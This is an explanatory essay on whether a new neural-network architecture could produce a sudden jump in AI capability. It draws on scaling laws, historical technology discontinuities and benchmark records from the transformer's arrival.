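# Whether a new architecture could cause a sudden jump in AI capability

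## What a jump is and how gains from architecture are measured

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and how information flows between them. Nearly all of today's large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformer models have improved along fairly smooth trends, and researchers disagree about whether a better architecture could cause a sudden jump above those trends.

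One argument for expecting a jump is that intelligence may be conceptually simple, in which case people would discover it in very few steps, each bringing a great deal of progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, rejects this argument as weak because people have invented many simple things before and jumps are still rare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments with language models that progress has consisted of long periods of refinement, interrupted by rare changes of architecture. *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) suggests a more gradual picture. Across 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, it found that training compute,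 the amount of calculation used to train a model, explains 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier. However, transformers dominated those years, so the finding is much better evidence about what separates developers who share an architecture than about what a different architecture would do.

### How an LSTM and a transformer process a sentence

A network that predicts the next word should continue "The letters in the drawer" with "were", not "was". It can only get this right if information about "letters" reaches the point where it makes the prediction, three words later.

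An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language modelling before the transformer, processes words in order. After each word it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers, from that word and the previous hidden state. Learned gates control how much of the old state is kept. Information about "letters" therefore has to pass through the updates for "in", "the" and "drawer" before it can affect the prediction, and in a long document there are thousands of such updates. Processing words in order also slows training, because the network cannot process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth.

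*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the chain. In its transformer, each position computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. At "drawer", the network multiplies that position's query with the key of every position so far, scales the scores, and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then sums the value vectors in proportion to those weights. If training has gone well, "letters" gets a large weight and its information arrives in a single step, whatever the distance. After this operation, called attention, a small further network transforms each position separately, and the whole procedure repeats through a stack of layers. Attention alone ignores word order, so the transformer also adds a numerical signal of position to each word.

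The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, but all positions in a layer can be processed at once during training, which suits processors that do many calculations in parallel.

Much else stayed the same when developers moved from LSTMs to transformers. They still trained networks to predict text by adjusting the networks' internal numbers little by little to reduce the error. A paradigm is a whole way of building AI, including the learning method and the data as well as the architecture, and it can change while the architecture stays the same. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, came mainly from a change in training. A forecast of "a new paradigm" is therefore easier to satisfy than a forecast of a new architecture, because it covers more kinds of change.

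### Loss and the scaling curve

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 18, the same uncertainty as an even choice among 18 tokens.

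Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of training data and in compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gave the relation a form that much later work uses. With N for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D for the number of training tokens:

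L(N, D) = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scaling removes, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and finite data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works out the best split by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. Putting that split back into the formula leaves loss as a function of compute alone:

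L(C) = E + a·C^(−α), where α = pq/(p + q)

This is the scaling curve of an architecture together with its training recipe. The constant a sets the curve's height, and the scaling exponent α sets how steeply the reducible part of the loss falls.

The exponents in scaling laws are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists 0.050 as the compute exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found (their formula had no E), and at that value halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. According to the textbook, scaling laws are influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers predict the performance of an expensive model from cheaper ones. Because the curve is so flat, an architecture that lowers the loss only slightly may still match the effect of a large increase in compute.

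### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a transformer has a loss of 2.90. Gundlach and colleagues put the irreducible loss in their experiments at 1.9, so the reducible part is 1.00. They also measured a scaling exponent of 0.093, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81. The loss then falls to 2.71, and perplexity falls from 18 to 15. A new architecture that reached 2.71 on the original compute budget would have a compute-equivalent gain of 10, because the old design would need ten times the compute to match it.

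Gundlach and colleagues define the gain more generally as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If both methods have the same exponent, f is constant and a single number describes the gain. If the exponents differ, as they appear to for LSTMs and transformers, the gain depends on C.

The estimated gain depends on the curve used to calculate it. The curve in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which used a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and different data, has an exponent of 0.154. On that steeper curve, the same 19% cut in reducible loss would be a gain of about 4× instead of 10×.

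Researchers estimate these gains in two ways. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changed one component at a time, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. They also changed several components together, which gave a 7.9× gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7×. Multiplying published efficiency gains together will therefore probably overestimate their combined effect.

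The other approach is statistical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a parameter or a token of data counts for more in models published later, then added a term for whether the model was a transformer. They estimated that the transformer cut reducible loss by 4.6%, a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. That interval is wide, and historical data can't easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger budgets, because the two arrived together. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, but researchers can only afford them at scales far below the frontier.

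Effective compute combines the two sources of progress. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, counting both data and algorithms as software. In the stylised account of Ho and colleagues, physical compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023 and algorithms contributed a further factor of 22,000, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

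A compute-equivalent gain can understate an architecture's contribution because it compares two designs at given budgets, while one of them may also make much larger budgets usable. Ho and colleagues note that their figure for the transformer could be too low for this reason. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a set of experiments on model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, similarly concludes that the main value of model improvements in general may have been to keep training feasible as models and computing clusters grew. If developers can train on a thousand times more compute because a new design runs well in parallel, the whole increase is counted as growth in compute.

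### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has the most explicit definition. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate and large if it is worth at least 100. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, since a surprising point in sparse or noisy data may mean little.

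The size of a jump depends a good deal on how one draws the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow something else, and favours the exponential in doubtful cases. The method subtracts elapsed time, so progress that only catches up with the trend does not count. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts also excludes measures that go from nothing to something, because every new invention produces an infinite jump in the number of copies of itself.

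A jump in level puts performance above the old trend, though it may then keep rising at the old pace. A change in the rate of progress makes performance pull steadily further ahead of the old trend, even if no single release stands out. Flight speed records showed both in 1956, when one aircraft put the record 19 years ahead of trend and average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour each year. Recent AI progress looks more like a change in rate. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. After one year at those rates, the frontier is 8 points above the slower trend, which is more than a year of progress at the slower rate, without any sudden jump. AI Impacts' procedure allows for such cases by starting a new, faster trend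 after two discontinuities in a row.

Whether a change counts as a jump depends as much on the measure as on the trend. AI Impacts gives the example of the cotton gin, which could be measured by the cotton it cleans per minute in ideal conditions, the cotton each worker cleans per day, the cost, or the number of gins in use. Each measure has its own history, so the same machine can be a jump on one and ordinary progress on another. For AI, the main candidates are loss, benchmark scores, and effects on the world such as revenue or scientific output. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, while benchmark scores count completed tasks. Effects on the world also depend on products and customers. Some improvements do not show up in loss at all. Gundlach and colleagues point out that training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making pretraining,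 the initial training on text, more efficient.

This partly resolves the disagreement at the start, because the two studies measured different things and both can be right. Gundlach and colleagues measured efficiency at reaching a given loss and found that progress was concentrated in a few steps. Mertens and colleagues compared benchmark performance across models from a few recent years and found that compute dominates.

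### Converting a gain into months

A compute-equivalent gain becomes a length of time once one assumes how fast effective compute normally grows. If it grows by a factor g each year, then t years of ordinary progress multiply it by g^t. A one-off gain of m is worth the t for which g^t = m:

t = ln m / ln g

The gain m comes on top of ordinary growth, so there is no elapsed time to subtract.

Let g be 12, the product of 4× a year from compute and 3× a year from software. The 10× gain of the imaginary architecture above then equals ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years of progress, or about 11 months. AI Impacts would count a jump as a moderate discontinuity if it delivered at least ten years of progress at once. An architecture would need a gain of at least 12^10, about 6×10^10, to do that. This is almost three times the total growth in effective compute, including hardware, that Ho and colleagues estimate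 for 2014 to 2023.

The value of g is an assumption. The compute part has reasonable support, since Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1× a year for notable models. The software part is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly 3× to 4× a year. The essay from Epoch AI puts it at 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. The experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* showed only 1.57× a year for data and model improvements together, but they used budgets of at most 10^19 operations, where gains that need scale or long texts would barely show up.

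| Yearly growth g | Assumption | Worth of a 10× gain | Gain needed for ten years at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4× compute, 10× software | 7.5 months | 1×10^16 |
| 12 | 4× compute, 3× software | 11 months | 6×10^10 |
| 6.3 | 4× compute, 1.57× software | 15 months | 1×10^8 |
| 3 | software only, 3× | 25 months | 59,000 |
| 1.57 | software only, 1.57× | 61 months | 91 |

If compute keeps growing, a 10× gain equals about half a year to a year and a half of progress, and the choice of software rate has little effect on this. The bottom two rows leave out compute growth, either because it has stopped or because the question is only about progress in software. In those rows the same gain is a much larger jump, and at the slowest software rate a 91-fold gain would meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

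Published figures sometimes differ only because they use different growth rates to convert a gain into time. Ho and colleagues describe the transformer's 7.2× gain as nearly two years of algorithmic progress, which is correct if that progress is about 3× a year. Measured against effective compute growing at 12× a year, the same gain equals nine and a half months.

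## How often technologies have jumped in the past

The more rarely technologies leap decades ahead of their trends, the more specific evidence we need to believe that a new architecture could make AI do so. AI Impacts collected historical cases to find out how often such leaps happen. Its researchers looked for candidates themselves, searched online, and offered a bounty for suggestions. They then picked measures with usable data, which gave them 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to deaths from syphilis, and checked each trend for discontinuities.

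Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Because one event can affect several trends, 63 separate events caused the 88 discontinuities found. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century, and the other 53 were smaller or less certain. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

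*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten large, robust events. Grace expects the data to contain errors but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Means and desire to build something huge |
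| SS Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Same, after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military demand for range |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
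| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 | Possibly a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | New physical principle and heavy spending |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | New class of materials |

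### Three of the cases in detail

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. If explosives had kept quadrupling in power every thousand years, this 2,250-fold increase would have taken about 5,600 years, not far from the 7,000 years that AI Impacts calculated from its data. Linear growth based on the same round numbers would have taken about three million years. The jump does not appear when explosives are compared by cost, since AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply.

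The jump in transatlantic speed in 1919 had a different cause. Alcock and Brown flew across at about 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liners, but aircraft had become fast gradually. The Wright Flyer could already reach about 30 miles per hour in 1903, a speed that record-holding liners did not average until around 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been just six years ahead of the trend. Aircraft kept getting faster over the next sixteen years, but none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, so all of those gains showed up in the transatlantic record at once.

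The 1957 missile followed the same pattern. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was certain to break the record by a wide margin. Anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted this.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Before 1986, the record temperature had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above roughly 30 kelvin. That year, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, which was surprising mainly because of its ingredients. A year later a related material, YBa2Cu3O7, passed 90 kelvin. At the old rate, that 60-kelvin increase would have taken about 146 years. After that, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

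Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a jump from a new architecture would also be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Which of these causes an architecture resembles

Some of the jumps needed hardly any new technology. AI Impacts thinks many of the records for ships and structures were broken mainly because someone had the means and desire to build something large. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners never managed to fill its holds. The equivalent in AI is a developer spending far more than anyone else to train a model with an existing architecture.

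Nuclear weapons depended on a source of energy far more concentrated than any chemical one. A new architecture could have a comparable effect only if today's networks lack something fundamental. One reader who commented on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others about how abruptly AI will progress, suggested that Yudkowsky sees general intelligence as different in kind from what neural networks do, much as nuclear energy was new physics, but the reader was not convinced by this view.

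Another commenter there pointed out that the order of theory and invention matters. Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient such engines could be, and early engines were extremely wasteful. The designers of the atomic bomb, by contrast, already had the physics and could calculate what would work. Researchers find neural network architectures largely by experiment, so in this respect a new architecture looks more like the steam engine, and its first version will probably leave a lot of room for improvement.

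The superconductor is a better analogy for a new architecture than the bomb. Researchers were searching a large space of possible materials and found a new family that could superconduct at much higher temperatures than the families they already knew. The George Washington Bridge may be another case. It followed a new theory of design and was much thinner for its length than earlier suspension bridges, although Grace is not sure that this explains its span. A new architecture could also resemble the transatlantic flight, improving for years in small experiments and overtaking the transformer only when it becomes practical at large scale. Such a jump would be partly predictable, at least to people who had seen the experiments.

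How often to expect a jump also depends on the kind of measure. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Only six trends tracked how well a product does its main job, and AI Impacts found two discontinuities among them, neither large. Loss and broad benchmark scores are more like these six measures than like ship size, so the overall frequencies are probably too high for them, though six trends is a small sample.

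### Chess, image recognition and Go

The investigation covered two measures of AI performance and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. For chess, AI Impacts used the best program's rating each year from 1984 to 2018 on a Swedish list. Progress was so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out on the graph.

The other measure was the error rate in ImageNet, a competition in labelling photographs. AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, won in 2012 and drew many researchers to neural networks. It is the closest case in the survey to a jump from a new architecture. Grace puts it only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend was based on just two years of results, so the estimate can't be very precise.

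The 21 case studies do not include Go, but a commenter discusses it under *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. The commenter classes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016, as a jump in investment rather than technology.

Ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves this fast. The same discussion roughly estimates how far ahead a hypothetical secret project would have been if it had cost $1 trillion when the leading AI projects cost about $100 million. At the rate training compute was then growing, spending 10,000 times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead, which would not count as even a moderate discontinuity. The absence of ten-year jumps in chess and image recognition is therefore little evidence against jumps of one to three years, which could still surprise the rest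 of the industry.

### Turning the cases into a prior

AI Impacts thinks the default chance of any particular large discontinuity is quite low. It found the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception unconvincing, but did not rule them out. The default chance is hard to quantify. The researchers found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends they studied, but they had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one.

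Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one. He then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. Among technologies with a big discontinuity, the first came on average 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will have a big discontinuity at some point.

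Multiplying the two gives 0.1% a year, or about 1% over a decade, for a technology we know nothing else about. For AI he raised the estimates to 30% and 2% a year, which comes to about 5.5% over a decade. He admits that this adjustment wasn't principled.

The average in the AI Impacts data is also about 0.1% a year for each trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two samples were chosen differently and one figure counts trends while the other counts whole technologies. AI Impacts raised the second problem in a reply to Sempere. A category as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so it may well include a jump even if jumps are rare in each one. Sempere checked his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, although medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad categories.

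The more measures one searches, the more likely one is to find a large jump. Suppose each measure has a 0.1% chance per year of a large jump, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one jump is about 1% for a single measure and almost 10% for a set of ten. AI benchmarks are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. Still, one participant in the discussion argued that it is right to count a jump in any of several measures, because a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, whether or not perplexity also jumped.

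Another commenter complained that almost any development can be made to look continuous with enough hindsight and variables, and suggested asking whether events moved faster than people could respond. Large ships may have developed gradually in Europe and still have shocked Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for continuity. For example, he counted wartime radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it through several versions.

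Individual cases are open to the same dispute. His full table, in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, lists the MOSFET, the transistor that made modern chips possible, as a plausible big discontinuity. Critics answered that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that the number of computations a dollar could buy kept growing at about the same rate when the device appeared in 1959. MOSFETs did prove far better for miniaturisation, but this took decades of further work, and a new AI architecture could easily have a similar history.

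The estimate is even lower for a jump at a particular moment. One commenter noted that the table covers the whole history of each technology, so its figures can't be used directly as the chance of a jump just when AI reaches human level.

People disagree about whether a jump caused by spending should count as a discontinuity. Sempere suggested that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, may have been one. It had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest model a few months earlier. A critic objected that OpenAI had followed a known scaling law and spent more money, so any jump was in investment, which outsiders can forecast separately. Another participant replied that several of the discontinuities in the AI Impacts survey also came from sudden investment. That is true, but it makes the survey weaker evidence that a new architecture could cause a jump. If the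 frequency of past jumps includes the Great Eastern, it combines the chance of a better design with the chance that someone pays for a very large version of an existing one.

### Byrnes's counterexamples

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a different and much more powerful kind of AI to replace today's language models. But in *Foom and doom 1* he concedes that, where the potential profit is extreme, it has been rather rare for a sudden breakthrough to unlock massive new capabilities that people could have had many years earlier. His exceptions are the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

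The torpedo bat, which has more of its weight where the player hits the ball, shows that a simple idea can go unused for a long time even in a sport as rich and competitive as baseball. Suitcase wheels are a similar example from an everyday product. But neither brought a massive new capability, and neither field had nearly as many researchers as AI does now. Bitcoin is a closer parallel because it was a new software design and became enormously valuable. However, few people were working on digital currencies when it appeared, and it took years to have much economic effect.

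Nuclear chain reactions brought a massive new capability, but the idea had not gone unused for decades. Grace notes that fission was a recent discovery when the Manhattan Project began, and that the project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. None of the four examples combines extreme profit, an intensive search, a long delay and a huge gain, as Byrnes's argument requires.

Byrnes also compares the search for a better kind of AI to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a $1 million prize. The comparison shows that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. But it fits AI imperfectly, because a partly correct idea about architecture, unlike an incomplete proof, can produce a somewhat better model, which competitors can notice and build on. His comparison to causal inference fits better. Researchers were confused about that subject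 for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework, so a simple idea about learning could have escaped notice too. Byrnes relies less on these precedents than on the human brain, which he takes as proof that important learning algorithms are still undiscovered.

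## What the transformer's arrival did to benchmark trends

The transformer is the clearest recent case of one architecture replacing another across a whole field, so benchmark scores from the years around 2017 are the most direct evidence about what a future replacement might do. The gains varied widely between benchmarks. Translation scores rose as soon as the transformer appeared, and training took less compute. In language modelling, the transformer was about a year and a half ahead of trend on one benchmark, but on another it took a year and a half to match the best LSTM. The largest gains came in 2018, on tests of language understanding, but by then researchers had started pretraining on large collections of text, which helped LSTMs too.

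### Translation

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for translation and tested it on two standard tasks, English to German and English to French. The usual score, BLEU, measures how much a machine's output overlaps with human translations of the same sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the transformer with three strong earlier systems. GNMT was Google's LSTM translation system. The mixture of experts was a recurrent network that sent each word to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. ConvS2S was Facebook's convolutional network, here an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Training compute is given in arithmetic operations.

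| System | Published | German BLEU | Training cost | French BLEU | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Sep 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3×10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4×10^20 |
| Mixture of experts | Jan 2017 | 26.0 | 2.0×10^19 | 40.6 | 1.2×10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | May 2017 | 26.4 | 7.7×10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2×10^21 |
| Transformer, base | Jun 2017 | 27.3 | 3.3×10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3×10^18 |
| Transformer, big | Jun 2017 | 28.4 | 2.3×10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3×10^19 |

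In English-to-German translation, the big transformer beat the best earlier single model by 2.4 BLEU points and the best ensemble by 2.0. The French result is less clear because "Attention Is All You Need" gives a score of 41.8 in its abstract but 41.0 in its discussion of the results. At the lower figure, the big transformer still beats every earlier single model but not the best ensemble. The base model scored lower than every earlier system the paper lists for French.

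Machine translation was already improving quickly before the transformer. The best single-model score in German rose by 1.4 points in the four months between GNMT and the mixture of experts. At that pace, the transformer's further gain of 2.4 points would have taken just under seven months, and it took five. Two results are a poor basis for a trend, but they don't suggest that the transformer's score was years ahead of its time.

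The saving in compute was more impressive. In German, the base transformer beat the mixture of experts with a sixth of its training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of at least 6×. That equals almost nine months of progress if effective compute grows by 12× a year, or about 20 months counting only software progress, at 3× a year. These compute figures are estimates from training time and processor speed. The figure for the big transformer, for example, corresponds to eight processors performing about 9.5 trillion operations a second for three and a half days. An architecture that keeps its processors busier will therefore appear to use less compute, even if it needs just as much useful arithmetic.

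Ho and colleagues cite a much larger saving from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the transformer matched a 2014 system at French translation with 61 times less compute. But that comparison covers three years of research, so the saving averages about 4× a year, close to common estimates of the ordinary rate of software progress.

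The transformer also did not produce all of the 61-fold saving. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation systems well before 2017, and according to lecture slides from MIT, the best recurrent networks used it to handle distant words. This raised the question of whether recurrence was needed at all, and Vaswani and colleagues showed that it was not. Anyone who dates the breakthrough to 2017 is therefore comparing the transformer with LSTMs that already had part of its design.

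### Language modelling

Researchers in these years mostly compared language models on three benchmarks, each with its own training and test text. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a transformer with a longer memory, lists most of the records below. The 2014 result comes from *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014). The scores are perplexities, so lower is better.

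| Benchmark | Words of training text | Best models without a transformer | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 1 million | 78.4 (Sep 2014), 57.3 (Aug 2017), 54.4 (Nov 2017) | 54.5 (Jan 2019) |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 37.2 (Dec 2016), 29.9 (Mar 2018) | 20.5 (Sep 2018), 18.3 (Jan 2019) |
| One Billion Word | 800 million | 51.3 (Dec 2013), 30.0 (Feb 2016), 28.0 (Jan 2017) | 23.7 (2018), 21.8 (Jan 2019) |

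Sceptics of a jump usually cite the Penn Treebank benchmark. A commenter on Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 discussion of takeoff speeds argued that it is hard to see transformers making a big difference to text prediction. According to the commenter, progress on Penn Treebank was roughly smooth from at least 2014 and continued at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models were coming out. The commenter allowed that progress might have sped up after 2017, since a change of pace is hard to see in data that start around 2013.

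The smooth improvement on Penn Treebank in 2017 and 2018 is little evidence about the effect of transformers, because it came from advances in LSTMs, which were still setting the records. Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 54.5 in January 2019, which only equalled what an LSTM had achieved 14 months earlier.

One month later, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI's GPT-2 had reached a perplexity of 35.8 without any training on the benchmark, when the record was 46.5. Between September 2014 and September 2018, the logarithm of the record perplexity had fallen by about 0.13 a year. GPT-2 lowered it by 0.26, or two years' worth, only five months after the previous record, which put it roughly a year and a half ahead of trend. However, GPT-2 was trained on about eight million web pages, while the earlier record holders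 had only the benchmark's million words, so most of the drop may be due to the data. Matthew Barnett, who posted a graph of Penn Treebank results in the same discussion, judged that GPT-3 was also ahead of schedule, by one or two years of ordinary progress, which he didn't find very shocking.

WikiText-103 is a better test of the architecture, because every model learned from the same text and there was enough of it to train a large network. *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) presented the first transformer to take the record, which lowered perplexity from 29.9 to 20.5 in six months. The logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.17 a year over the previous 15 months. At that rate the improvement would have taken a little over two years, so the transformer was again more than a year and a half ahead of the trend. That trend is very short,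 but this is the most visible jump in the language modelling record.

Progress on the One Billion Word benchmark did not accelerate when transformers arrived. The logarithm of the record perplexity fell by about 0.2 a year between late 2013 and early 2017, mostly because of larger LSTMs, and by about 0.12 a year over the next two years, as transformers replaced LSTMs.

### Language understanding and the effect of pretraining

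The 2018 results that convinced many researchers of the architecture's value came from transformers trained first to predict text and then on specific tasks. GLUE, a benchmark from April 2018, combines nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. An LSTM with attention had the best early score, 68.9. In June, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenAI's GPT, which scored 72.8. In October, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model that scored 80.5.

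These gains were large and quick, but GLUE was only two months old when GPT appeared, so there was no earlier trend to show how many years of progress they represented. The larger gain, from GPT to BERT, was also between two transformers. Devlin and colleagues trained a smaller BERT about the same size as GPT, and it scored 79.6 to GPT's 75.1 on an average that leaves out one of the nine tasks. BERT had learned from more text and in a different way. GPT predicted each word from the words before it, while BERT filled in hidden words using the text on both sides. The full-size BERT, with about three times as many parameters, scored 82.1. Since the architecture was nearly the same, better training and a larger model explain the rise from GPT to BERT.

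SQuAD tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a paragraph from Wikipedia. Systems are scored by F1, which measures the overlap between their answers and the correct ones. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi et al., 2016) reported a score of 81.1 for an ensemble of LSTMs. By the time BERT appeared, the record was 91.7, and BERT raised it to 93.2. At the average pace of the previous two years, that 1.5-point gain would have taken about three months. BERT's lead was 5.1 points on a harder version of SQuAD, which adds questions the paragraph doesn't answer, but that version was only a few months old.

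Pretraining did not depend on the transformer, and two methods that used pretrained LSTMs came out before GPT. In January 2018, Howard and Ruder introduced ULMFiT in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. They pretrained an LSTM on Wikipedia, adapted it to tasks such as sorting film reviews, and cut errors by 18–24% on most of the datasets they tried. A month later, Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced ELMo in *Deep Contextualized Word Representations*. They used the internal states of pretrained LSTMs as input to other systems, which raised their baseline system's SQuAD score by 4.7 points.

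An experiment in the GPT paper comes close to separating the effects of pretraining and architecture. The full system averaged 74.7 across a set of tasks. Without pretraining, the average fell 14.8 points to 59.9. When Radford and colleagues kept the pretraining but replaced the transformer with an LSTM, it fell 5.6 points to 69.1. Even the 5.6 may overstate the architecture's effect, because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve.

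On the other hand, the transformer made large-scale pretraining much easier, because its parallel training let developers train bigger models on more text in the same time. The experiment doesn't measure this benefit, because it compares final scores and not the time or money it took to reach them. In 2018 the architecture and the training method reinforced each other, so any division of credit between them is partly arbitrary.

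### What the statistics add

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth 1.8 years of algorithmic progress, or about a fifth of the gain from algorithms over nine years on a logarithmic scale. Their estimate uses many more results than the records above. They used perplexities on Penn Treebank, WikiText-103 and a smaller version of WikiText. The usable models were 103 transformers and 127 others, mostly recurrent networks.

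Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, estimates that the Chinchilla scaling laws were worth 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. Those laws only changed how developers divide a training budget between model size and data. The transformer, the most important new architecture of the decade, was therefore worth one to three times as much as the scaling laws, at least when measured by loss.

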